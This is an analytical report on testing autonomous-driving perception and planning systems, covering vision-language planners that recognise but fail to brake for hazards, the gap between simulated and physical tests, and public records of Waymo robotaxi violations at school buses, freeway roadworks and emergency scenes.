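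The 54.2% score is better than it looks because the highest possible score for a car that could only brake was 75%. The score averages four warning times, and at half a second, stopping for even the nearest vehicle, five metres away, would have required a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. A car limited to braking at 8 metres per second squared or less could not have stopped in time in any of the half-second cases. The test used real images, but the obstacle type had appeared in training, so the result supports transfer from pasted objects to real ones but provides no evidence about new types of object.

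### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Before choosing a path, the Alpamayo models write a short description of their intended action. In NVIDIA's scenes, inserting a pedestrian usually changed this description to an instruction to slow down or stop for that pedestrian, yet most of the resulting plans still didn't include enough braking. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that pretraining often lets these models recognise new hazards but not act on them.

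Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested the same idea on Alpamayo 1.5. They used pairs of CARLA scenes from Fail2Drive that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. Given one blocked and one clear scene, a linear classifier fitted to the model's internal encoding of the images would rank the blocked one as more dangerous 99.8% of the time. Even so, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

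The plans seemed to depend on the car's recorded speed instead. In 273 real driving scenes with a stationary object ahead, the length of the planned path correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and at 0.009 with the distance to the object. Most of these objects were parked at the kerb and required no braking, so this result alone doesn't show a dangerous error. In CARLA, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

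They then used the obstacle's true position to nudge the path towards a safe stop as the model generated it, without changing the model's weights. Collisions in the plans fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all those that remained involved obstacles only eight metres away. The model contained the information and could produce a braking plan, so the fault lay in the connection between the two.

This supports the conclusion for pedestrians and plain obstacles, with some qualifications. First, recognition was sometimes poor. Alpamayo 1.5 described the pasted car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because vehicles ahead are usually moving in their training data. Second, once ReCogDrive had learned to brake, the braking transferred fairly well to animals, so the original problem may have been a lack of braking examples more than difficulty in generalising the action.

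The third qualification, which matters most for a semantic classifier, is that information a fitted classifier can extract in one setting may not be usable in the next. When Cercola and colleagues applied their CARLA-trained detector of blocked lanes to reconstructions of real drives, it could no longer distinguish hazards from harmless scenes. Refitting it on the new images restored detection, so the encoding still held the information. But the refitted version was better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than at distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a moving one, and the difference between an extended and a folded stop arm is even subtler.

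*Commit2Drive* (2026) gives a reason for caution about using the model's written text as the classifier instead. In simulated driving, a model called ORION gave answers to questions about hazards that contradicted its own perception system on 12.9% of frames, and the answers were wrong in 84% of the disagreements that could be scored. Cercola and colleagues found that adding Alpamayo's text to their best visual detector raised recall by 0.9 points and false alarms by 16.7 points.

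### Recorded footage, obstacles and rules

In a recording, other road users don't react to what the planner decides. ReactBench-AD also scores a single plan for the next four seconds, but a real car replans many times in that period and might brake harder as it gets closer. Replanning didn't help Alpamayo 1.5. Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle in 24 reconstructions of real drives and let the model replan as it approached. The model had a frontal collision in about four out of five runs, compared with one in four without the stopped vehicle. These reconstructions are also partly artificial.

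Longer recordings wouldn't easily solve this, because human drivers avoid these situations. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a few frames.

Avoiding an obstacle is also simpler than obeying a traffic rule. A plan that drove past a school bus with its stop arm out would get full marks on ReactBench-AD as long as it hit nobody and stayed on the road. The same editing method could still turn real pictures of stopped buses into the stop-arm pairs suggested for CARLA, with the reported speed showing that the car is driving past. The two images in a pair might differ by only a few hundred pixels.

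## Comparisons of simulated and physical testing

LSRE labelled 81% of frames correctly on its variants in the CARLA simulator, but this score could overstate or understate its accuracy on the road. The score is too high if the simulator leaves out something that would make the classifier fail. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this error false confidence. The score is too low if the classifier fails only because of some oddity of the simulator.

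One review covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception and 96 compare the car's behaviour, but only eight report pass rates or how often the automated system disengaged. Researchers therefore know much more about how closely simulators reproduce real driving than about whether simulated and real tests produce the same pass or fail results.

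### Five gaps between a simulator and the road

The most obvious difference between simulated and physical tests is appearance. *REAP* (2026) reports that CARLA's computer-drawn models leave a noticeable visual gap to reality, so its automated parking system uses a different kind of simulator. For a semantic rule, the gap matters most in small features such as the red lamps on a school bus. A renderer might draw a lamp as a red disc that switches on and off, whereas a real lamp looks faint in direct sun and the camera may capture it between flashes.

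A second difference is that simulated drivers and pedestrians follow a script. When a simulated ambulance approaches, every car might pull over at the same distance and in the same way. Real drivers hesitate, brake in the middle of the lane, or follow the ambulance through the gap. A classifier could learn to recognise the cars pulling over in unison instead of the ambulance, and would then miss an ambulance that other drivers hadn't noticed yet.

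Simulated tests have gaps in coverage because a simulator contains only the scenes that someone thought to build. If nobody scripts a road worker waving traffic through a red light, the tests cannot measure how the classifier handles it. The scenes that do exist may also be less varied than they look. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the main CARLA benchmarks reuse a small set of assets, the 3D models from which a simulator assembles its scenes. A tester could place the same ambulance model at a new junction at dusk and call it a variant, but a classifier that had memorised that model's shape could still pass. To test reactions to animals, Gerstenecker and colleagues had to add 17 animal models to a modified version of CARLA, and all their routes are still on one map. Testers should therefore publish how many different 3D models they used and how many appear in both the training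 and the test clips.

The labels can differ too, because a script can label a frame by the position of the stop arm even when the arm is not visible to any camera. In a simulated copy of the Atlanta incident, where Waymo said that the arm was out of the car's view, the script would label every frame of the illegal pass unsafe. A person labelling the real footage might mark some of those frames safe. If the classifier also called those frames safe, its output would count as a miss in the simulator and as correct on the real footage. Lead times also shift, because a person may mark the start of the hazard only when the arm comes into view.

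The last gap is in how the world responds to the car. This hardly matters for a classifier that only raises an alarm. But if the alarm makes the car brake, the driver behind may stop, hoot or overtake, and the classifier has to judge what happens next. In a simulator, the world responds only in the ways that someone programmed.

### Matched tests on a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) describe *Mind the Gap!* as the first comparison of simulated and physical tests of a complete self-driving system. They used a 1:16-scale electric car that steered by camera around an 11-metre indoor track, and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car, the track and the room. They trained three steering networks twice, once on 30 laps driven by hand in the simulator and once on 30 physical laps. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

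The researchers next distorted the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 distortions, including noise, blur, artificial fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 tests in the simulator and 285 on the physical car. They scored every run by how badly the car left the track and how early. The simulated and physical scores were identical in 58% of the tests, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%.

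Requiring identical scores is strict, because the car has to leave the track in the same way and in the same section in both tests. A developer might only want to know whether a test that passes in the simulator also passes physically. Combining two of the published tables gives an approximate answer, because the tables disagree by one or two runs for each network.

| | Physical car stayed on track | Physical car left the track | Total |
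|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car stayed on track | 61 | 25 | 86 |
| Simulated car left the track | 18 | 181 | 199 |
| Total | 79 | 206 | 285 |

Counted this way, the two settings agreed in 85% of tests. Two unrelated sets of results with the same failure rates would still agree in 59% of tests, because the distortions were so severe that most runs failed in both settings.

Failure in the simulator was a good predictor of physical failure here, since 91% of the tests that failed in the simulator also failed on the physical car. A simulated pass was less reliable, because 29% of the tests that passed in the simulator failed on the physical car. For DAVE-2, the network that passed most often in the simulator, 43% of the simulated passes failed physically.

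These percentages would change if failures were rarer. In this experiment, the simulator reproduced 88% of the physical failures and wrongly failed 23% of the tests that the physical car passed. If the same rates held for a better system that failed only 5% of its physical tests, about 26 of every 100 tests would fail in simulation, but only four or five of those failures would be real. Less than 1% of the simulated passes would be wrong.

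The simulator overstated the car's performance most when Stocco and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast or saturation of the images. The simulated car passed 18 of these 45 tests and the physical car passed seven. Simulated tests may therefore also overstate how well rules that depend on flashing lamps work, although the researchers changed the images digitally and not the lighting in the room. With added noise, the simulated car passed 15 of 60 tests and the physical car passed 17. The simulator understated performance when the researchers overlaid an adversarial pattern designed to push the steering to one side. The physical car did better than the simulated one in 16 of those 36 tests and never did worse.

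In normal driving, the distributions of steering commands in simulated and physical tests were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track differed. Comparing only the networks' outputs would therefore have missed some of the gap between the two settings. Each setting had its own trained networks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in training rather than from the simulator.

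### Two simulators, then four ways of testing

One way to deal with an unreliable simulator is to check its results against a second one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes "digital siblings", a pair of general-purpose simulators that run the same road scenarios, and gives priority to the failures on which both agree. Together they predicted a lane-keeping system's failures in a digital twin better than either did alone. But a digital twin is itself a simulator, so the result doesn't show how well they would predict a physical car's failures. Both simulators may also leave out the same effect, such as the glare around a lamp, and then their agreement is no evidence of how the system handles it.

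In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used the model car again but avoided the problem of separate training by training one camera network on real images from 50 laps and using it in every setting. They also tested a system that detects obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and has no learned perception. They added two mixed settings between pure simulation and fully physical driving. In one, the real car drove while its software received simulated images. In the other, the software received real images with virtual obstacles pasted in, much as in ReactBench-AD.

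The "hard" layout put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The table gives failures out of the number of runs.

| System and layout | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles in real data | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy layout | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera network, hard layout | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 | 3/3 |
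| Depth-sensor system, hard layout | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 | 0/3 |

On the hard layout, a camera network failed in simulation but not in physical testing. In the mixed settings, replacing the simulated motion with a real car's motion made no difference, but replacing the simulated images with real ones removed every failure. The appearance of the simulated images therefore caused the failures.

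In the unfamiliar room, the error went the other way, and a network that passed in simulation failed every physical run. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suggest that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid how different the room looked to a real camera. This matters particularly for tests of generalisation, because the simulated version of a new place may lack the details that make it new.

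Testing in simulation also failed to reveal the depth-sensor system's weakness. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, all the failures on the hard layout disappeared, so perception had caused them. The difference between the simulated and physical paths also fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulated car's movements were far from accurate (its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre, compared with 1.8 for the real car), but this mattered less than what its sensors detected.

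These are small numbers. If the depth-sensor system had the same failure rate in both settings, a split as uneven as four failures against none would occur about 8% of the time. Five failures against none is much harder to attribute to chance, but all ten runs used the same layout. Those runs show that a simulator can be consistently wrong about one layout, but not how many other layouts it would get wrong.

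### Is success in a simulator necessary?

Simulated tests are safer than physical ones and easier to control. A tester can have a car drive past a stop arm without risking injury, repeat the scene a thousand times with the same traffic, or change only the colour of the bus. The paired routes in Fail2Drive exposed shortcuts through this kind of isolated change. Gerstenecker and colleagues write that robustness in CARLA is "not sufficient for real-world robustness", but argue that it is "a necessary prerequisite".

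A system can fail in the simulator and still pass the physical test, so passing in simulation is not strictly necessary. The camera network did this on the hard layout, though only with a model car. It had learned from real images, and it failed in the simulator because the simulated images looked unfamiliar.

A paired test would not have prevented the mistake, because the network passed the easy layout in the simulator and failed the hard one. A tester comparing the two would have concluded that it couldn't cope with obstacles on bends. But the unfamiliar images may have made its steering slightly worse everywhere, causing failures only where there was little room for error. An appearance gap can therefore look like a failure to generalise, even when the tester means to change only the layout.

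The claim is stronger for planners trained in CARLA, as most in Fail2Drive were. Unfamiliar rendering can't explain why TransFuser++ failed when a warning sign was missing from the roadworks. But a company would retrain such a planner on real footage before using it on the road. Real roadworks vary more than CARLA's, so the retrained planner might never learn to depend on the sign, or it might learn some other shortcut that CARLA doesn't contain.

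A version of LSRE for real cars would need a new encoder and new training clips, so it would in effect be a different classifier. LSRE's simulator score is therefore evidence about its training method, and only indirectly about any classifier used in a real car. A failure in CARLA is best treated as a reason to run a particular physical test, not as proof that the system will fail it.

### Failing on the same cases

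A classifier can get similar scores in simulated and real tests while failing on different scenes. Suppose it judges 100 real school-bus violations and a simulated copy of each, and misses 20 in each set, for a recall of 80% both times. If it misses the same 18 violations in both sets, the simulator predicts real failures very well. If only four misses overlap, that is what chance would produce (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and fixing the simulated misses might not fix any of the real ones.

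Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real one: in its pixels, in the features inside the network that processes it, in the network's output, or only in the part of the output that affects safety. The last of these ignores harmless differences, such as whether the network detects a pedestrian 200 metres away when the car is moving slowly. It also counts a shared mistake as a match, so the images match if the network misses a nearby pedestrian in both.

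In symbols, let f be the network, let S keep only the safety-relevant part of its output, and let D be a description of the scene. A synthetic image x made from D is faithful if

S(f(x)) = S(f(y)) for at least one real image y that fits D.

A photorealistic simulated image can still produce a different answer from the real image it matches, because the network may be sensitive to the small pixel differences that remain. The words "at least one" make the definition rather weak, since countless real images fit a description such as "school bus, arm out, dusk", and a network may well make any given mistake on one of them. A useful test therefore has to choose the real image in advance.

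The experiment used 90 street photographs from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. The researchers restyled each photograph to look like CARLA and made two more versions with an image generator, one guided by the photograph's outlines and the other by its depth map. The scene stayed the same, so the versions differed only in appearance. The researchers ran three object detectors and counted the nearby objects that a detector found in one version but not in another. They also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the number of disagreements for the best and worst combinations.

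| Detector | CARLA style | Generated from outlines | Generated from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The CARLA style was clearly the best match for two of the detectors, but for SSD300 the images generated from outlines matched about as well. A simulator can therefore be a reasonable substitute for real roads when testing one network and a poor one when testing another, so a developer can't rely on a general rating of its realism.

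Every entry in the table represents more than one disagreement per photograph between the real and synthetic versions. In one published example, the detector missed two of the six nearby cars in the real photograph. In the synthetic version, it found both but missed a different one, so its results differed for three cars even though the totals differed by only one.

Adjusting the images helped a little. For the CARLA style, the best settings gave 12% to 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. The researchers chose and scored the settings on the same 90 photographs, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new photographs. They also treated any object below a certain size as too distant to matter. This would not suit the school-bus rule, where a stop arm a few pixels wide can decide the label.

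### Rebuilding real scenes

A matched test of a semantic classifier needs simulated copies of real clips. Many recent simulators make them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and can then draw it from positions where the camera never was. This narrows the appearance gap and also helps with coverage, because the scenes are recorded on real roads rather than invented by a designer.

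*DecoupleGS* (2026) tests whether a planner, UniAD, behaves the same way on real images and simulated copies of them. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres on real images. It rose to 0.82 metres (about 8% higher) on images from the paper's own simulator, and to between 0.94 and 1.15 metres (up to about 51% higher) on images from three others. These averages don't show whether the planner made its large errors in the same scenes. The test also provides no evidence about feedback, because the planner did not control the car.

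*Cam2Sim* (2026) sets up a comparison that includes driving. It uses a research car's drive along a public street to rebuild the street in CARLA, including the parked cars. A second version keeps the CARLA reconstruction but renders the camera images with Gaussian splatting. If a steering network failed in plain CARLA and succeeded in the second version, CARLA's rendering would be the likely cause of the failure.

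A car that can steer in simulation can leave the recorded path and need camera views that were never filmed. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating a complete 3D vehicle from a single recorded view, using a generator adapted with 600,000 images of about 20,000 real vehicles. A plausible guess at a vehicle's hidden side is probably good enough for ordinary traffic, but when a school bus is filmed from the right, the hidden side is the one with the stop arm. Whether the arm was out cannot be determined from that view, and a generator trained mainly on ordinary vehicles may leave the arm off.

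Generating a whole scene from a text description makes its labels less reliable. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao had ChatGPT describe the KITTI photographs and DALL-E 3, an image generator, draw new pictures from the descriptions. They could not precisely control how many vehicles appeared or where, so instead of comparing individual objects they compared only the overall rate of misses for nearby ones. Similarly, a prompt for "a school bus with its stop arm extended" could produce a bus with its arm folded, and a developer who took the label from the prompt would then train the classifier on a wrong label. Someone therefore has to check each generated clip, which removes one of the main advantages of simulation, its automatic and exact labels.

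A matched study of the school-bus rule would be fairly easy to run. Testers could hire a bus, park it empty on a closed road, drive past it with the stop arm out and with it folded, and rebuild each pass in a simulator. They would then run the same classifier on the real and simulated versions of each clip. The precision of the result would depend on how many violations the classifier missed on the real footage, not on the total number of clips. If it missed ten and also missed eight of those in simulation, the 95% interval for the share of misses reproduced would run from 49% to 94%.

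Testers would find more of the failures that the simulator misses, for the same effort, if they chose carefully which passed tests to repeat on the physical car. For the 86 tests that passed in the simulator, Stocco and colleagues measured how much each network's steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. Repeating only the half with the most variation would have exposed 21 of the 25 missed failures. The other four came from tests with less variation, so testers would need to repeat some of those too.

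## Records of robotaxis on public roads

Driverless taxis encounter stopped school buses, ambulances and roadworks in ordinary traffic, and some of their failures are documented in public records. The most detailed records concern Waymo, whose software is not public. They describe what the complete driving system did, including its planner and remote staff, but not the output of any classifier inside it. Unlike the simulator experiments, they also cover what happened after a company had repaired a failure and its cars kept driving.

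### The school-bus recall

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 with one incident on file, in which a Waymo car drove around the front of a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that other incidents had probably occurred. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) later reported six cases in the city between May and 11 November.

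In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis driving around stopped school buses between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

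Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the repair. In its report to NHTSA, the company traced the problem to a 20 August software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The change caused the behaviour described in the opening section, in which a car waiting for a school bus drove on because its software treated it as an obstruction. The repair, which Waymo rolled out between 5 and 17 November, gave staying stopped priority over moving out of the way.

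According to this account, the cars recognised the bus but responded wrongly because of an update to another part of the system. A test score for a rule therefore applies only to the release that the developer tested, even if the classifier has not changed since.

The account doesn't explain every incident. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release, which reached most cars in mid-September, but Atlanta's count goes back to May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, but the two districts had counted 25 incidents by late November. Some of the other 13 may never have led to a citation, but at least the earliest probably had a different cause. Austin's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The recall describes only cars that were "stopped or stopping".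 A car that never stops is more likely to have missed the bus or its signals, although a planning error could produce the same result.

### Violations after the repair

According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". By 1 December, Austin had recorded a twentieth violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, the video from 19 December shows an adult and a child crossing the road in front of a Waymo car that slows but doesn't stop.

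The district had complained even earlier, on 20 November, that five violations occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence that the repair failed, because some cars didn't get it until 17 November.

Austin's figures alone can't show whether the repair reduced the rate of violations. The district recorded 19 in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and five more in the next seven and a half weeks. If its schools were open for about five weeks of that second period, an unchanged rate would have produced about seven violations. A count of five is compatible with a true average from about two to 12, so the rate could have fallen by three-quarters or not at all.

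In early December, Waymo and the district held a four-hour session in one of the district's car parks. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo later called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned. Different makes of bus and light patterns belong at step 3 of the scale in the opening section, where the rule stays the same but the decisive cue looks different. Waymo's interest in them suggests that its engineers thought recognition, as well as the planner's priorities, might be part of the problem.

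School Transportation News quotes the transport director as saying that two or three violations followed the session. These violations don't show that the data was useless, since Waymo may not yet have used it in the cars' software. The session was close to the matched study suggested in the previous section, but it used empty buses in a car park, without the queues, low sun and passing lorries that can hide a lamp on the road.

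The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the agency later began looking into another passing in Austin, on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether an earlier repair to 2,895 Waymo vehicles was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's central finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of that repair. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

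Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. Most incidents can come after a repair that helped if the later period is longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 12 school weeks before a repair and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA's actual numbers could resolve this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that the agency had marked the total as confidential. The query does show that the failures continued after every car had the new software.

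Waymo's statement has a similar weakness, because not every incident leads to a citation. The first event in Waymo's recall report led to none, and the company found it only by monitoring its cars. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### The remote worker's answer

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a five-lane undivided road in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

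The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the arms still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The district's count does not distinguish this violation from one by a car that failed to detect the bus, although this car had stopped and sent a question that named the right rule. Its software must have treated an active school bus as at least possible, but the NTSB does not say what probability it assigned. The immediate error was the worker's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which would also cover why the worker answered wrongly and why the car acted on an answer that its own cameras might have contradicted. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*,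 expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Asking for help is a sensible response to an uncertain scene, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of the classifier. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses. The cars decide on their own in 900 cases and get nine wrong. They ask workers about the other 100, and the workers get two wrong, bringing the total to 11 violations. Better training for the workers could cut the total to nine without any change to the classifier. The count can also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because when a worker correctly answers "yes", the stop counts as a success even if the software could not identify the scene.

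A developer with access to the car's logs could tell these cases apart by recording the classifier's margin score just before each question. For the 12 January event, a clearly negative score would mean the classifier was right and the worker overruled it. A score near zero would mean the classifier gave no clear answer and the worker made the decision.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in late 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that, according to the company, construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had called the September school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A year later, roadworks and a police operation led California to ban the driverless cars from its freeways.

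The first three rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. The last row comes from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and its date comes from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into roadworks | What the cars did |
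|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned closure |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Entered an active closure |

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the May events, and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began rolling out the new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The Burlingame closure followed about four months later.

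According to the recall report, the cars entered roadworks because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different failures for a classifier. A car might recognise that the lanes are closed and still steer between the cones to avoid something it rates as more dangerous, such as a vehicle braking ahead, and better recognition would not help in that case. The report doesn't specify how many of the seven Bay Area cars failed in each way.

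Waymo's remedy was new software meant to recognise freeway roadworks better and give them more weight against other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car might be in roadworks, which should reduce the harm from a mistake when the classifier is uncertain.

In the Phoenix events, the first cue was a sign at the ramp, and the cars may have had to act on it before seeing any cones. In the paired simulator tests, one planner failed at roadworks without cones and another failed without the main warning sign. A system that relies on cones, like the first planner, could miss a ramp closure, though nothing in Waymo's report shows that its cars had learned this shortcut.

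Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and keep cars out of them. These changes could prevent many incidents without improving the classifier. Closures the company knew about in advance would then be a poor test of recognition, because the cars might never get near them. The classifier would matter most at closures the company didn't know about, such as those after a crash or a burst pipe.

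The 16 entries also amount to far fewer than 16 independent results. They happened on only four dates, and cars with the same software probably met the same closure one after another, so the entries are related much like neighbouring frames from one simulator clip. The record is therefore weak evidence about how often Waymo's cars fail at roadworks in general. It does show that when one car misjudges a closure, several more can make the same mistake on the same day, a risk that human drivers pose less often.

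On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. The department said the cars' freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety. Waymo said the recent encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in all its other markets, but continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel.

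### Ambulances and patrol cars

In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and demanded solutions from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas has tightened its rules and will require robotaxi operators to have licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

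CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a video from the emergency response to a fatal shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo car stands in the road as an ambulance tries to get through, then inches forward without clearing the way until a police officer gets in and drives it off. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient. His service contacted Waymo about its concerns, but neither the service nor Waymo described a specific fix.

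If Waymo's account is right, the car recognised the ambulance but chose a manoeuvre it couldn't finish quickly enough. In that case, a classifier for the ambulance rule would have correctly raised an alarm, but the alarm would not have helped. The video alone can't confirm this, because a car that hadn't recognised the ambulance and was edging forward for another reason might have looked much the same.

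In the second incident behind California's ban, on 6 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break. They were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them. Drivers must usually get out of the way of an emergency vehicle with its lights on and let it go by, but in a traffic break they must stay behind it. On the five-step scale, this is a new rule with familiar-looking vehicles. A classifier trained only on cars yielding to ambulances might rate overtaking a slow patrol car in a free lane as safe.

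The June recall software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in roadworks. Neither Waymo nor the department has published the reason the car tried to pass on 6 November, so it is unclear whether that condition contributed to the failure.

### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the rule applied. The public records contain a rough count of failures but almost no information about how often the rule applied.

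Sources report different numbers of failures. The Austin district had recorded 24 violations by mid-January. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to one defect. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's November filing lists eight Austin citations. These figures could all be right, since they may cover different periods, causes or types of record.

Austin's count is high partly because all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin, software sends suspected violations to BusPatrol, the company that supplies the cameras, whose staff discard the doubtful ones before the police decide whether to issue a citation. Violations that the software misses go unrecorded, as do those in cities whose buses have no cameras. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January.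 These totals don't show whether the cars behaved better in Atlanta, met fewer buses there, or committed violations that more often went unrecorded.

The only public figure for the number of encounters comes from Peña, whom Blad quotes as saying that Waymo's cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". This figure is national, so dividing Austin's violations by it would understate Austin's failure rate. For example, if Austin recorded one violation a week and "thousands" meant 5,000 encounters, the result would be 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%.

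That calculation divides failures in one city by encounters in all of them. If Austin accounted for 5% of the encounters, the denominator would be 250. Peña also didn't define an encounter, which could include driving behind a moving bus or past a parked one. If the lights were flashing and the arm was out in a fifth of the 250, the rule would have applied 50 times, and the failure rate would be 1 in 50, or 2%. Both shares are invented, but plausible values for them change the answer a hundredfold. "Thousands" is also vague and could mean 2,000 or 9,000.

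Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Austin's police told FOX 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing school buses, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. The police didn't give Waymo's share of the traffic. Waymo's cars broke the rule more than three times as often as the average vehicle if they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but about a third as often if they made up 1%. The event of 12 January at least shows that human drivers are a low standard for comparison, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars.

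An assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24. This is a reasonable point about learning from mistakes. All of Waymo's cars run the company's software, so one violation should in principle be enough to correct every car, but in Austin the violations continued after the first. The comparison isn't a fair measure of how often each fails, because one driver meets a few stopped buses a week and a whole fleet meets many more.

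Exposure also changes over time, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 3,871 in July 2026. The two recalls used different criteria, but if the fleet grew by that much, the same failure rate per encounter would have produced about a quarter more violations. A new school term, a larger service area or a change in opening hours could have a similar effect.

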